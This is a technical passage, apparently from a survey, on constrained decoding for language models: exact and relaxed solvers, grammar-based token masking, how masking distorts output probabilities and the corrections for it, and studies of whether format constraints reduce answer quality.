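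For counting, the automaton is the smaller form instead. It can check with two states whether a text has an odd number of `b`s, but a single factor for this rule would have to cover every position. For the rule that *n* decisions must all differ, both forms grow exponentially, although the automaton's number of states, 2ⁿ, grows more slowly than the factor graph's largest table. An automaton is itself a chain-shaped factor graph, so FactorDLM can combine the two forms. In one test, the model had to write a JSON record that declares two users and then refers to them. Only about half of the records had correct references with an automaton for the JSON syntax alone, and none was valid JSON with factors for the references alone. The combined graph guaranteed both valid JSON and correct references.

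Su and Zhang tested FactorDLM on nine benchmarks. The columns give the percentage score without rules, with the best permitted output at each step, and with selection among eight permitted candidates.

| Task | Dream-7B: no rules | Rules | Selection | LLaDA-8B: no rules | Rules | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, 3 people | 42.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 83.5 | 99.0 |
| Trip planning | 19.9 | 92.1 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 72.2 |
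| Arithmetic puzzle | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| JSON with references | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 92.0 |
| The same, variable length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| The same, with free text | 0.0 | 22.9 | – | 0.0 | 26.3 | – |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 26.9 | 100 | – | 33.7 | 100 | – |
| Graph colouring | 2.7 | 100 | – | 0.9 | 100 | – |
| Queens on a chessboard | 0.0 | 100 | – | 0.0 | 100 | – |

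Every output obeyed every rule, and enforcement added between 0.4% and 6.9% to the running time. The three scores of 100% are weak evidence of how good the models are. Each Sudoku had a unique solution, which enforcing the rules would produce even if the model gave every digit the same score. In the colouring and queens tasks, any permitted output counted as correct.

The model's scores matter more in the meeting task, because the rules permit many schedules and the aim is to fit in as many meetings as possible. Dream reached 55.8%, below the 62.6% that Su and Zhang got from random scores. LLaDA did better than random, but shuffling its scores between positions raised the result slightly, from 83.5% to 86.6%. Its advantage apparently came from skipping fewer meetings, not from matching people to suitable times. On the arithmetic puzzle, the rules permit 96 expressions and only one is right,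 so the models' 1.0% and 1.4% are about what guessing would achieve.

Before running, FactorDLM calculates how large its tables will be and rejects any problem over a set limit. For 4×4 Sudoku the width is 9, so the largest table has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, exactly the limit. The system rejected 110 of the 1,483 chessboards because their tables would have had 10⁸ to 10⁹ entries. The table above excludes these boards, and counting them as failures would lower 100% to 92.6%. The graph for trip planning exceeded the limit at seven cities, so Su and Zhang instead used a list of every permitted itinerary, which had a median of five entries.

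A specialised automaton can still be the better choice. Dang and Ermon left out Sudoku's row, column and box rules because including them would make the automaton exponentially larger. But for 4×4 grids, Su and Zhang built one that enforces all these rules with only 502 states, and it ran slightly faster than FactorDLM.

FactorDLM was 13.6 times faster on average than CP-SAT, a general constraint solver, on problems where the rules stayed the same and the scores changed. This was partly because FactorDLM prepared its elimination plan once and reused it. When both systems started afresh each time, it was 7.1 times faster. The comparison covers only the eight settings in which CP-SAT proved all its answers optimal.

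### The most probable output and the best of several

The selection columns show the results of a test of whether the highest-scoring permitted output would still score highest if the model could use the whole text. Su and Zhang drew eight permitted schedules and wrote each as a sentence, which the model scored by predicting each token from all the others. On three-person meetings, choosing the best-scoring sentence raised the share of optimal schedules from 53% to 97% for LLaDA and from 12% to 49% for Dream. Selection did better than the single highest-scoring output in all nine combinations of model and group size, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

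In the cases where selection won, the solver had correctly maximised a sum of separate scores for each position. That sum may not reflect how well the choices fit together, and a more exact solver could not have fixed this.

Selection lowered accuracy on trip planning, because the single best output was already close to the best candidate available. It also takes more than ten times as much model computation. It is unclear how much of the gain on meetings comes from the model's proposals, because there were at most 57 permitted schedules and Su and Zhang did not try the same scoring on eight random ones. The JSON result is more convincing, because eight random permitted records would include a correct one at most 0.7% of the time.

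FactorDLM can also list the eight highest-scoring permitted outputs from a single prediction instead of sampling candidates, which raised Dream's share of optimal three-person schedules to 92%. The sampled schedules came from several prediction steps, and repeated exact steps can produce a distribution very different from the first step's. On the arithmetic puzzle, the two distributions assigned over half of their probability differently, far more than sampling noise would explain.

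### When the exact solution costs too much

One option is to solve only the linear relaxation. If the solution contains fractions, rounding them can lose both feasibility and optimality, but the relaxed score is still an upper bound on the best permitted score. With the three overlapping names, the bound was 6.5 and the best permitted choice scored 5. Even without knowing that this choice was the best, one could conclude from the bound that it was at most 1.5 below the optimum.

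Lagrangian relaxation instead removes the rules that make the problem hard and charges a price for breaking them. Write each of these rules as *g*ⱼ(*y*) ≤ 0 and give it a price *u*ⱼ ≥ 0. The solver computes

*D*(*u*) = max over all *y* of [ *f*(*y*) − Σⱼ *u*ⱼ *g*ⱼ(*y*) ]

For a permitted output, every *g*ⱼ(*y*) is zero or negative, so subtracting *u*ⱼ *g*ⱼ(*y*) can't bring the value inside the brackets below *f*(*y*). *D*(*u*) is at least as large as that value, so no permitted output can score above *D*(*u*) for any choice of nonnegative *u*ⱼ.

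If the output that achieves *D*(*u*) obeys every rule, and *g*ⱼ is zero for every rule with a positive multiplier, then the multiplier terms vanish and the output's score equals the bound, which proves the output is optimal. Otherwise, the solver raises the multiplier of each rule the output breaks, lowers the multiplier of any rule it satisfies with slack, and tries again.

In the example with two entities, the separate best choices were a location, a person and "kill", which break the rule *K* − *P*₁ ≤ 0. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.3 on this rule, "person" for entity 1 rises from −0.799 to −0.499 and beats "location" at −0.598. "Kill" falls from −0.511 to −0.811 but still beats "none" at −1.204. The separate choices now obey all the rules, and *K* − *P*₁ is zero, so the answer is certified as the best. For the three overlapping names, however, no multipliers push the bound below 6.5,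 so the method can't certify the best choice. If it stops early, its current output may also break a rule.

Dual decomposition uses the same idea to combine two specialised solvers. Rush and Collins (2014), in *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference*, stress how many kinds of algorithm it can work with. Suppose each word needs a label and no label may appear twice. The Viterbi algorithm can maximise the sequence model's score *f*(*y*) but can't apply the rule. An assignment algorithm, which matches words to labels, can find a labelling *z* without repetitions but can't handle the links between neighbouring labels. With a price *u*ᵢ for every combination of word and label, the bound is

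max over *y* of [ *f*(*y*) + Σᵢ *u*ᵢ *y*ᵢ ] + max over permitted *z* of [ −Σᵢ *u*ᵢ *z*ᵢ ]

The Lagrange multipliers may be negative here because they enforce an equality. When *y* and *z* are the same labelling, the multiplier terms cancel and leave *f*(*y*), so the bound is at least as high as the score of any permitted labelling. If the two solvers return the same labelling, it is permitted and its score equals the bound, so it is optimal. If their labellings still differ when time runs out, *z* satisfies the rule but may not be the best labelling.

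Adjusting the penalties for constraint violations for every input takes time. *Learning to Speed Up Structured Output Prediction* trains a small classifier on the solver's earlier answers to guide the search as good penalties would. The test task was again labeling names and relations in news sentences.

| Method | Time (ms) | Outputs that obey all rules | F1, entities | F1, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
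| ILP solver | 239 | 100% | 0.827 | 0.482 |
| Greedy search without rules | 170 | 29% | 0.822 | 0.334 |
| Greedy search with rules | 844 | 100% | 0.800 | 0.572 |
| Search with the learned guide | 136 | 96% | 0.822 | 0.447 |

The learned guide guarantees neither constraint satisfaction nor optimality, so the system still has to check each output when a constraint is hard. Greedy search with rules gives up only optimality, but it was slower than the exact solver. It also had the best results on relations, which shows that the output with the highest model score isn't always the most accurate.

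A system can also score a short list of candidates and return the highest-scoring one that passes every rule. This gives a permitted output whenever the list contains one, but a better permitted output may exist outside the list. On five-person meetings, LLaDA's eight sampled schedules included an optimal one only 37% of the time, so no method of choosing among them could have returned an optimal schedule more often than that. The result is optimal among all permitted outputs if the list contains every one of them, as with the trips, or if the system generates candidates in descending order of score until one passes.

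A solver can also stop at a time limit and return the best permitted output it has found, which may not be optimal. If it has found none, it needs a fallback. Many solvers also keep a bound on the best possible score, so they can report how far from optimal the answer might be. Eurasia Review describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so stopping then would have given a route at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%, longer than the shortest. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

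## Masking tokens while a language model writes

Exact search over whole texts is rarely practical with an ordinary language model, so systems that need valid JSON or code usually enforce the rule one token at a time, by masking. When the rule is a grammar, researchers call this grammar-constrained decoding.

### From a grammar to a mask

An engine, the program that computes the masks, works alongside the model:

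1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema or grammar into an automaton or parser.
2. After each token, the parser reads the new characters and updates its state. The state might record that the text is inside a string in the second field of an object.
3. From this state, the engine works out which tokens would leave a text that can still be completed. It permits the marker that ends the text only if the text is already complete.
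4. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The decoder replaces the logits of forbidden tokens with minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.
5. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and samples a token.

Suppose a field must contain `true` or `false`, and the model gives a probability of 0.45 to `yes`, 0.30 to `true`, 0.15 to `false` and 0.10 to everything else. After masking and rescaling, `true` has 0.67 and `false` has 0.33.

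The third step is the difficult one, because a grammar describes text in symbols such as keywords, numbers and brackets, and a model's tokens rarely match these symbols one to one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the keyword `bvand`, which a model may begin with the tokens `b` and `v`. After these two tokens, the keyword could still become `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`. The parser has not advanced, because no symbol is complete. A separate component, the lexer, keeps track of the unfinished symbol.

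A single token can also cover several symbols. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) includes a generated script in which the token `({` ends one part of the grammar and begins the next. The paper's decoder takes such a token back and has the model choose again. The new token must begin with `(`, which already matched, and continue with something the next part of the grammar permits. The model can then choose `({` again if a brace may follow.

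So an engine has to test tokens character by character instead of looking up the next symbol, and even a relatively small vocabulary, such as that of the code model CodeLlama, has 32,000 tokens. XGrammar, a widely used engine, does most of this testing in advance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2* that the engine sorts the tokens for each state of the grammar into three groups: always accepted, always rejected, and dependent on context. A token made of two closing braces depends on context because it is valid only if at least two objects are open. While the model writes, the engine looks up the stored groups and checks only the tokens that depend on context.

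Two grammars that describe the same texts always produce the same masks, but the masks may take longer to compute with one grammar than with the other. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars for arbitrary strings of `a`s and `b`s. The first adds one letter at a time, while the second joins any two shorter strings, which gives a ten-letter string 4,862 possible parses. They prove that, for an engine that keeps every parse available, the work per token grows with the square of the text's length under the second grammar and stays constant under the first.

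### Rules that change during a tool call

Precomputing masks works well when many requests share a grammar. Agent requests may not, because each may offer a different set of tools, and each tool has its own schema for its arguments. The constraint also changes within a reply, since the model may write ordinary prose until it names a tool and must then follow that tool's schema.

XGrammar-2 switches between two modes within a reply. In free mode, it accepts any text while scanning for tags, such as one that starts a call to the tool `get_weather`. When that tag appears, the engine switches to the grammar for the tool's arguments, and it returns to free mode once the arguments are complete.

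When the grammar changes between requests, the engine reuses parts of earlier grammars. Li, Dong and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but 25% of the grammars' parts had appeared before when each request had 10 tools, and 96% had appeared before when each had 500.

XGrammar-2 also computes many masks only when the model reaches the state that needs them, which moves work from the start of a request into generation. On a collection of about 11,000 JSON schemas, this cut the preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 45 to 722 microseconds. Reusing parts then cut the time per mask to 334 microseconds. For rules such as "at most 1,000 items", a simple engine creates a separate state for every possible count. XGrammar-2 replaces most of those states with a counter, which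 also reduced the preparation time to 5 milliseconds and the time per mask to 126 microseconds.

On realistic tool calls, XGrammar-2 took about 10 milliseconds to compile a grammar, while the original XGrammar took over 1,000. Four models of up to 8 billion parameters generated text at most 6% slower with XGrammar-2 than without any constraint. The overhead can be this small because the CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the model, so each step takes roughly as long as the slower of the two.

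### What a mask can enforce

A mask can enforce any property if a program can tell from the text so far whether a valid ending still exists. Syntax is the standard example. Enforcing types and variable names requires more than a context-free grammar, because what may come next depends on earlier declarations.

Li, Rahili and Zhao built a checker of this kind for sLua, a simplified version of the programming language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. The checker keeps a table of the variables in use and their types, and uses it to fill in small grammars as the program grows. After `local power_decrease: number =`, it allows only expressions that produce a number. For comparison, they ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without constraints, and it wrote a function there instead.

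One system uses sLua, a restricted scripting language, to generate new abilities for characters in a computer game during play, when no programmer can fix a crash. In this setting, every finished script provably runs to its end without errors. This is largely because sLua has no null values, no lists that can grow and no recursive functions, and because the system stops any `while` loop after 100 rounds. In an unrestricted programming language, no checker can decide for every program whether it will halt.

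Precomputed masks work poorly for this task because the rule changes with almost every symbol. The decoder instead draws a token from the model's distribution and checks only that token. If the token is invalid, the decoder excludes it and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as masking, and one check is usually enough because the model's first choice is mostly valid. This method produced 7.6 tokens per second. Two methods that compile each new rule into a token-level automaton produced 2.0 and 1.5, and decoding without constraints produced 18.9.

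In 80 attempts per method, the constrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, produced working scripts more often than any unconstrained model. It failed only when it did not stop writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the results and gave 90 or more to 38 of its own sets of scripts and 33 of the constrained model's. Both models could correct failed attempts. The mask guaranteed that a finished script would run, but not that it would make a good ability or match its description.

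A checker can also be too strict. Li and colleagues, who developed AdapTrack, used a type checker for TypeScript. They attribute some lower test scores to the checker's limitations, since it should have accepted programs that pass the tests.

### Why masking changes the probabilities

A mask leaves out *h*, the chance that the model, continuing freely, ends with a permitted text. The formula from the previous section for the exact next-token probabilities follows from Bayes' rule. Let *s* be the text so far, *v* a possible next token, *p*(*v* | *s*) the model's probability for it, and *E* the event that the finished text is permitted, so that *h*(*s*) = P(*E* | *s*). Then

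P(*v* | *s*, *E*) = *p*(*v* | *s*) · P(*E* | *sv*) / P(*E* | *s*) = *p*(*v* | *s*) · *h*(*sv*) / *h*(*s*)

where *sv* is the text with *v* added. These probabilities sum to one because *h*(*s*) is the average of *h*(*sv*) over the model's next tokens.

Masking replaces *h*(*sv*) with a yes-or-no test, *m*(*sv*), which is 1 if at least one permitted text begins with *sv* and 0 otherwise:

*q*(*v* | *s*) = *p*(*v* | *s*) · *m*(*sv*) / Σ *p*(*w* | *s*) · *m*(*sw*), summing over all tokens *w*

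The mask gives a 1 both to a token after which the model would almost certainly finish correctly and to one after which it almost never would. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the exact probabilities at a given step if and only if *h* is the same for every permitted token. For example, if a rule restricts only the next token, *h* is 1 for every permitted token, so masking is exact.

Özgü and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example adapted from Park and colleagues. A model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with probability ½. The constraint is that a string that starts with 0 may contain only 0s, so the permitted strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 are equally probable under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17 once the other strings are excluded.

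| First digit | Model's probability | *h* after this digit | Exact probability | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

After a 0, the model has a 1/16 chance of writing the four more 0s it needs. At the start, *h* is 17/32, so the exact probability of starting with 0 is ½ × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. The mask allows both digits at the first step and leaves each with probability ½. If the first digit is 0, the mask then forces every later digit to be 0, so 00000 appears half the time. Each of the other 16 valid strings has probability 1/32.

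The distortion favors the texts on which the mask intervened most, because rescaling at each step divides by the probability that the mask left in place. On the way to 00000, the mask removes half the probability four times, which multiplies the string's probability by 2⁴, from 1/32 to 1/2. The mask removes nothing from strings that start with 1, so each stays at 1/32.

The same arithmetic explains the toy model's results in the first section. After `x`, the mask leaves only a sixth of the probability, so `xb` rises sixfold, from 0.10 to 0.60, while `ya` rises only from 0.35 to 0.40.

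### How large the distortion can be

One way to measure the distortion is total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the binary strings it is 1/2 − 1/17, or 0.44. Nie, Meng and colleagues (*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, 2026) measured it for Qwen3-8B on rules simple enough for them to compute *h* exactly. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. On strings of balanced brackets it was 0.996, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. This case is extreme because the model had only about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string without masking.

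With a simpler model, masking produced more deeply nested bracket strings, with an average length of 5.85 compared with 2.77 under the exact distribution.

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, or the masked distribution if a mask has already been applied to the large model's probabilities. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of models and rules, where the output's distance from the masked distribution was at most 0.007.

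### Learning from dead branches

Computing *h* exactly is intractable for general grammars, so the corrections estimate it or work around it. ASAp, a 2024 method by Park and colleagues, refines its estimates of *h* using earlier samples. It starts by assuming that *h* is 1 for every permitted token, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates accordingly.

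In the binary example, suppose the first sample is 00000. The mask removed half the probability after each of the first four 0s, so ASAp now estimates *h* after the first 0 as (½)⁴ = 1/16, which is the correct value. The next sample then starts with 0 with probability 1/17. But if the first sample starts with 1, the mask removes nothing, and ASAp's estimate for 0 doesn't change.

A real grammar has far more branches than a few samples can cover. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On one task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the exact distribution than samples produced by masking alone. Özgü and colleagues found that a single sample took about 84 minutes on a full grammar for SQL, the database query language.

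AdapTrack uses the same kind of estimate but applies it to the text it is currently writing. When the mask removes probability, AdapTrack recalculates how probable each earlier token should have been. It then keeps that token with a probability equal to the new figure divided by the old one, and otherwise goes back and chooses a different token. If the first binary digit is 0, the calculation runs as follows:

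| 0s written so far | Estimate of *h* after the first 0 | Updated probability of starting with 0 | Chance of keeping the first 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/17 | 9/17 |

The chance of starting with 0 and keeping it throughout is ½ × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17, which is the correct probability. In the PyTorch example from the first section, once the checker has ruled out `matrix_rank`, AdapTrack keeps the token `matrix` less than 1% of the time. Otherwise it goes back, which allows the model to write `linalg.matrix_rank`.

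Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions whose names became longer in version 2 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The code models tended to write the old names. With DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and the version 2 rules, greedy masking produced the right name 11.0% of the time and AdapTrack 50.6%. They built this test to expose the problem. On 1,000 real GitHub files that use the same functions, the gain for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B was smaller, from 35.6% to 49.3%.

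AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking under the version 1 rules and 60% more often under the version 2 rules. Going back at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit. AdapTrack's proof of exactness covers only the relative probabilities of texts it has already explored. It still treats every unexplored continuation as valid, so an output from a large grammar does not follow the exact distribution.

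### Monte Carlo corrections

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids estimating *h*. It starts with a masked sample and repeatedly proposes a replacement, accepting or rejecting each proposal so that the chain settles into the exact distribution. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generate every proposal with masking, so every text in the chain is valid. In their simplest version, each proposal is a completely new text. Let *r* be a text's probability under the model divided by its probability under masking. The chain accepts a new text *y* in place of the current text *x* with probability

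min(1, *r*(*y*) / *r*(*x*))

In the toy model, *r* is 0.10/0.60 = 0.167 for `xb` and 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 for `ya`. The chain always accepts a move from `xb` to `ya`, but accepts the reverse move only 19% of the time. The share of `xb` falls from 60% at the start to 41% after one step, 31% after two and 23% after five, approaching the exact figure of 22%.

Other versions keep the beginning of the current text and rewrite the rest. One of them is more likely to start rewriting where the model was uncertain. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. On standard test problems, ten steps of the simplest version reduced it about fivefold compared with masking. The versions that rewrite only part of the text reduced it by a factor of two or slightly more. These figures are approximate because the calculation covers only texts that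 appeared in the samples.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also checked whether better samples are more useful. They generated 100 test files for the database program SQLite and gave them to a fuzzer, a tool that alters test inputs at random to find bugs. Only 2 of 500 texts the model wrote without constraints were valid, so retrying until one passed was impractical. The table shows the share of code branches the fuzzer reached in an hour for SQLite and for a library that reads XML files.

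| Source of the test files | SQLite | XML library |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp | 29.9% | 11.1% |
| Markov chain, ten steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

The Markov chain figures come from the version that rewrites uncertain places. It reached the most branches but was not the closest to the exact distribution, so variety may matter more than exact probabilities for finding bugs. Running ten steps takes up to eleven generations per text.

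Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel. Each has a weight, which the algorithm multiplies at every step by the total probability of the tokens the mask allows. From time to time, the algorithm resamples by dropping texts with low weights and copying those with high ones. Suppose ten copies of the toy model write under a mask, and six start with `x` and four with `y`. After the second token, each `xb` has a weight of 0.167 and each `ya` has a weight of 0.875. The totals are 1.0 and 3.5, or 22% and 78%, which are the exact shares. With few texts, the shares are only approximate, and a good branch is lost if no copy takes it. The amount of computation grows with the number of texts. Lew and colleagues framed constrained generation this way in 2023, and Dang, Song and colleagues later combined the approach with a simpler model that estimates whether a text will satisfy the rule.

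Another way to estimate *h* is to let the model continue several times from each candidate token and count how often the result is valid. In Nie and colleagues' tests with a simple model and balanced brackets, eight trials per candidate reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but took about 86 model runs per position. A one-token lookahead estimate, which needs no extra model runs, reduced the distance to 0.359. On three JSON formats, the lookahead estimate increased the distance.

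### Estimating validity from the parser

In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues proposed SHIM, a correction that uses a small model to estimate *h* from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token, all of which the masking engine already has. They trained the small model on 1,000 texts that the language model wrote without constraints, labelling each token by whether the finished text was valid. Fitting the small model takes at most five minutes per grammar. During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of the estimate to each permitted token's logit. Forbidden tokens stay forbidden, so SHIM gives the same guarantee as masking.

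The table compares SHIM with Syncode, a masking engine, using the language model Mistral-7B. Its figures are averages over 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers.

| Method | KL divergence from the exact distribution | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
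| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

Logistic regression was closer to the exact distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It also took less time, probably because it steered the model away from choices that force long endings. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage because it had only 100 samples per grammar to learn from. In a smaller test, Özgü and colleagues found that Markov chain Monte Carlo took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM to produce each valid text.

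Logistic regression improved on masking for three of four database queries, but for the fourth, which combines two tables, the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375. SHIM is only approximate, partly because two different texts can leave the parser and lexer in the same states even though the language model would continue them differently. The method also needs valid texts to learn from. At the SQLite task's rate of 2 in 500, a training set of 1,000 texts would contain only about four valid ones.

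### Dead ends and endless repetition

If the engine correctly tests whether a valid ending exists, the decoder always has a permitted token. A weaker test can lead to a dead end. For example, if a checker lets the model declare a variable of a type for which the program can't produce a value, no valid token remains after the equals sign. Slow checks can also block progress. In the TypeScript tests, Li and colleagues restarted generation whenever the type checker spent more than 60 seconds on one token.

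A more common problem is a text that could end but does not, like the endless opening braces in the first section. JSON also allows any amount of white space between its elements, so if the mask blocks the token the model would have written, a space may be the most probable token left, and then another. Larger units can repeat too. Every failure of the constrained model in Li, Rahili and Zhao's game was endless repetition, which they cut off at 1,500 tokens. They see it as part of the wider distortion, in which the model gets a constraint slightly wrong and masking then forces it into a text it would almost never have written.

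One remedy is to tighten the grammar. Outlines, another masking engine, now allows only a single space where JSON permits any number, although this does not stop other kinds of repetition. Lowering the probability of recently used tokens can break a loop but does not remove the distortion. Estimating *h* addresses the cause more directly if a text counts as valid only when it finishes within the length limit, because *h* is then close to zero for a text that is starting to loop.

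A designer can guarantee an ending by building the length limit into the rule. The engine then tracks the minimum number of tokens needed to complete the text and forbids any token that would leave too few to finish. The result is always complete and valid, but a text that was looping will still contain the repeated part, followed by the shortest valid ending.

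## Whether output constraints lower the quality of answers

Researchers disagree about whether forcing language models to follow a format makes them reason worse. Their measurements range from a loss of over 40 percentage points to a gain of over 60, partly because many comparisons change the prompt, the rule and the space for reasoning at once.

### Evidence of harm

The dispute took shape with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models with free text, with written instructions to use a format, and with JSON mode, a provider's setting that forces valid JSON. The paper averages its results over nine versions of each prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also gave a schema. Llama 3 8B scored 75.1%, 64.7% and 48.9% in the same three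 conditions. Only the prompt changed between these conditions, so masking can't explain the losses.

JSON mode did worse still on a task that asks the model to join the last letters of several words. Every reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo in this mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before working through the problem. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. Some prompts also contained mistakes. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Before Constraining* that two prompts told the model to pick one of "four choices" but listed seven.

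A short format can also prevent a model from writing out intermediate steps. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it writes each token. Intermediate steps get around this limit because the model can read each one when it works on the next. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that if a grammar permits only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links is probably outside this class, but a model of the same kind can do it if the grammar lets it write intermediate steps first.

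The proof doesn't cover a JSON schema with a free-text field for reasoning, because that schema permits infinitely many outputs. An unconstrained model that answers in one word faces the same limit. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on word problems with variables in place of numbers. For eight of the nine, masked answers scored at least as well as unconstrained answers without working. Unconstrained answers with working beat the masked ones for seven models and tied for two. Most of the models therefore lost accuracy by skipping the working, with or without a mask.

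The most worrying figures come from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which covers small models that can run on a phone or laptop. Three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters solved 1,000 simple problems each. Ray compared a prompt asking for JSON with a mask that enforced a schema containing only an answer field.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100% |
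| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers in a usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid outputs with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Much of the loss disappears if only usable answers count, although this average combines losses for two Qwen models with a gain for SmolLM2. In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B filled in a calendar entry for each of 200 requests. All its outputs were valid with and without the mask, but the mask cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 failures with the mask, 102 had only the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept.

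### Why masking cannot make a permitted answer less probable

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions masking does no harm. Fix the prompt and the reasoning the model has already written, and let *y*\* be the correct answer, a sequence of *T* tokens. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens at step *t*, after the earlier tokens of *y*\*. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by *Z*ₜ. If the rule permits *y*\*, its probability becomes

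P_mask(*y*\*) = P(*y*\*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T)

Every *Z*ₜ is at most 1, so the division can't lower the probability. The division raises the probability if the mask removes a token with positive probability at any step.

This is compatible with the distortion described in the previous section. In the toy model, masking made both permitted texts more probable. If `ya` is correct, masking raises its probability a little, but it raises the probability of the wrong answer, `xb`, much more.

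The same calculation applies to a whole output, reasoning included. Every permitted output becomes at least as probable as before, so accuracy with the mask cannot fall below the share of unmasked outputs that were both correct and permitted. Any loss must come from outputs that would have been correct but that the mask forbids. The proof's conditions can fail in several ways:

- **The rule forbids the correct answer.** Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers around a block of code. A mask that requires an opening brace first rules this out, even if the receiving program could have removed the fence. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.
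- **The correct answer has several forms.** Suppose a model writes `1/2` 80% of the time and `0.5` 10% of the time, and both count as correct. If a mask permits only decimals, the model may still begin with `1`, find the slash forbidden and stop there. Accuracy then falls from 90% to about 10%, although `0.5` is no less probable than before.
- **The mask changes the reasoning.** The proof holds the reasoning fixed, but a mask that applies from the first token also restricts the working. One XML grammar in *The Format Tax*, a study described below, forbids the characters `<` and `>` inside the reasoning, so the model can't write an inequality in the usual way.
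- **The prompt changes too.** A designer who adds a mask usually also adds instructions about the format, and the proof doesn't cover their effect.

For a gain, the mask must also remove some probability along the path to the correct answer. If the model already follows the rule, the mask has nothing to remove and so has no effect.

### Measurements with the same prompt

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved the tasks, and the largest extracted answers from the other models' text. The researchers distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the structure of the answer, a validity constraint also rules out impossible answers, and a reasoning constraint controls how the model reaches its answer. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, the validity constraint required an answer of exactly four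 letters.

These figures are percentages of correct answers, all obtained with the same prompt. In every row except the last, the model reasoned in free text before writing its answer in JSON.

| Model and task | No mask | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, four names | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, eight names | 22.4 | 22.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, four names | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
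| Qwen3.5-9B, four names, reasoning inside the JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |

The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, for Llama. Some of the gains came from fixing the format of answers, such as turning "h e n e" into "hene", which a short script could also do. In other cases the constraint corrected an actual error. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its working but answered "oya", and a rule requiring four letters produced "oyaa". A designer can write such a rule only if they know something about the answer in advance.

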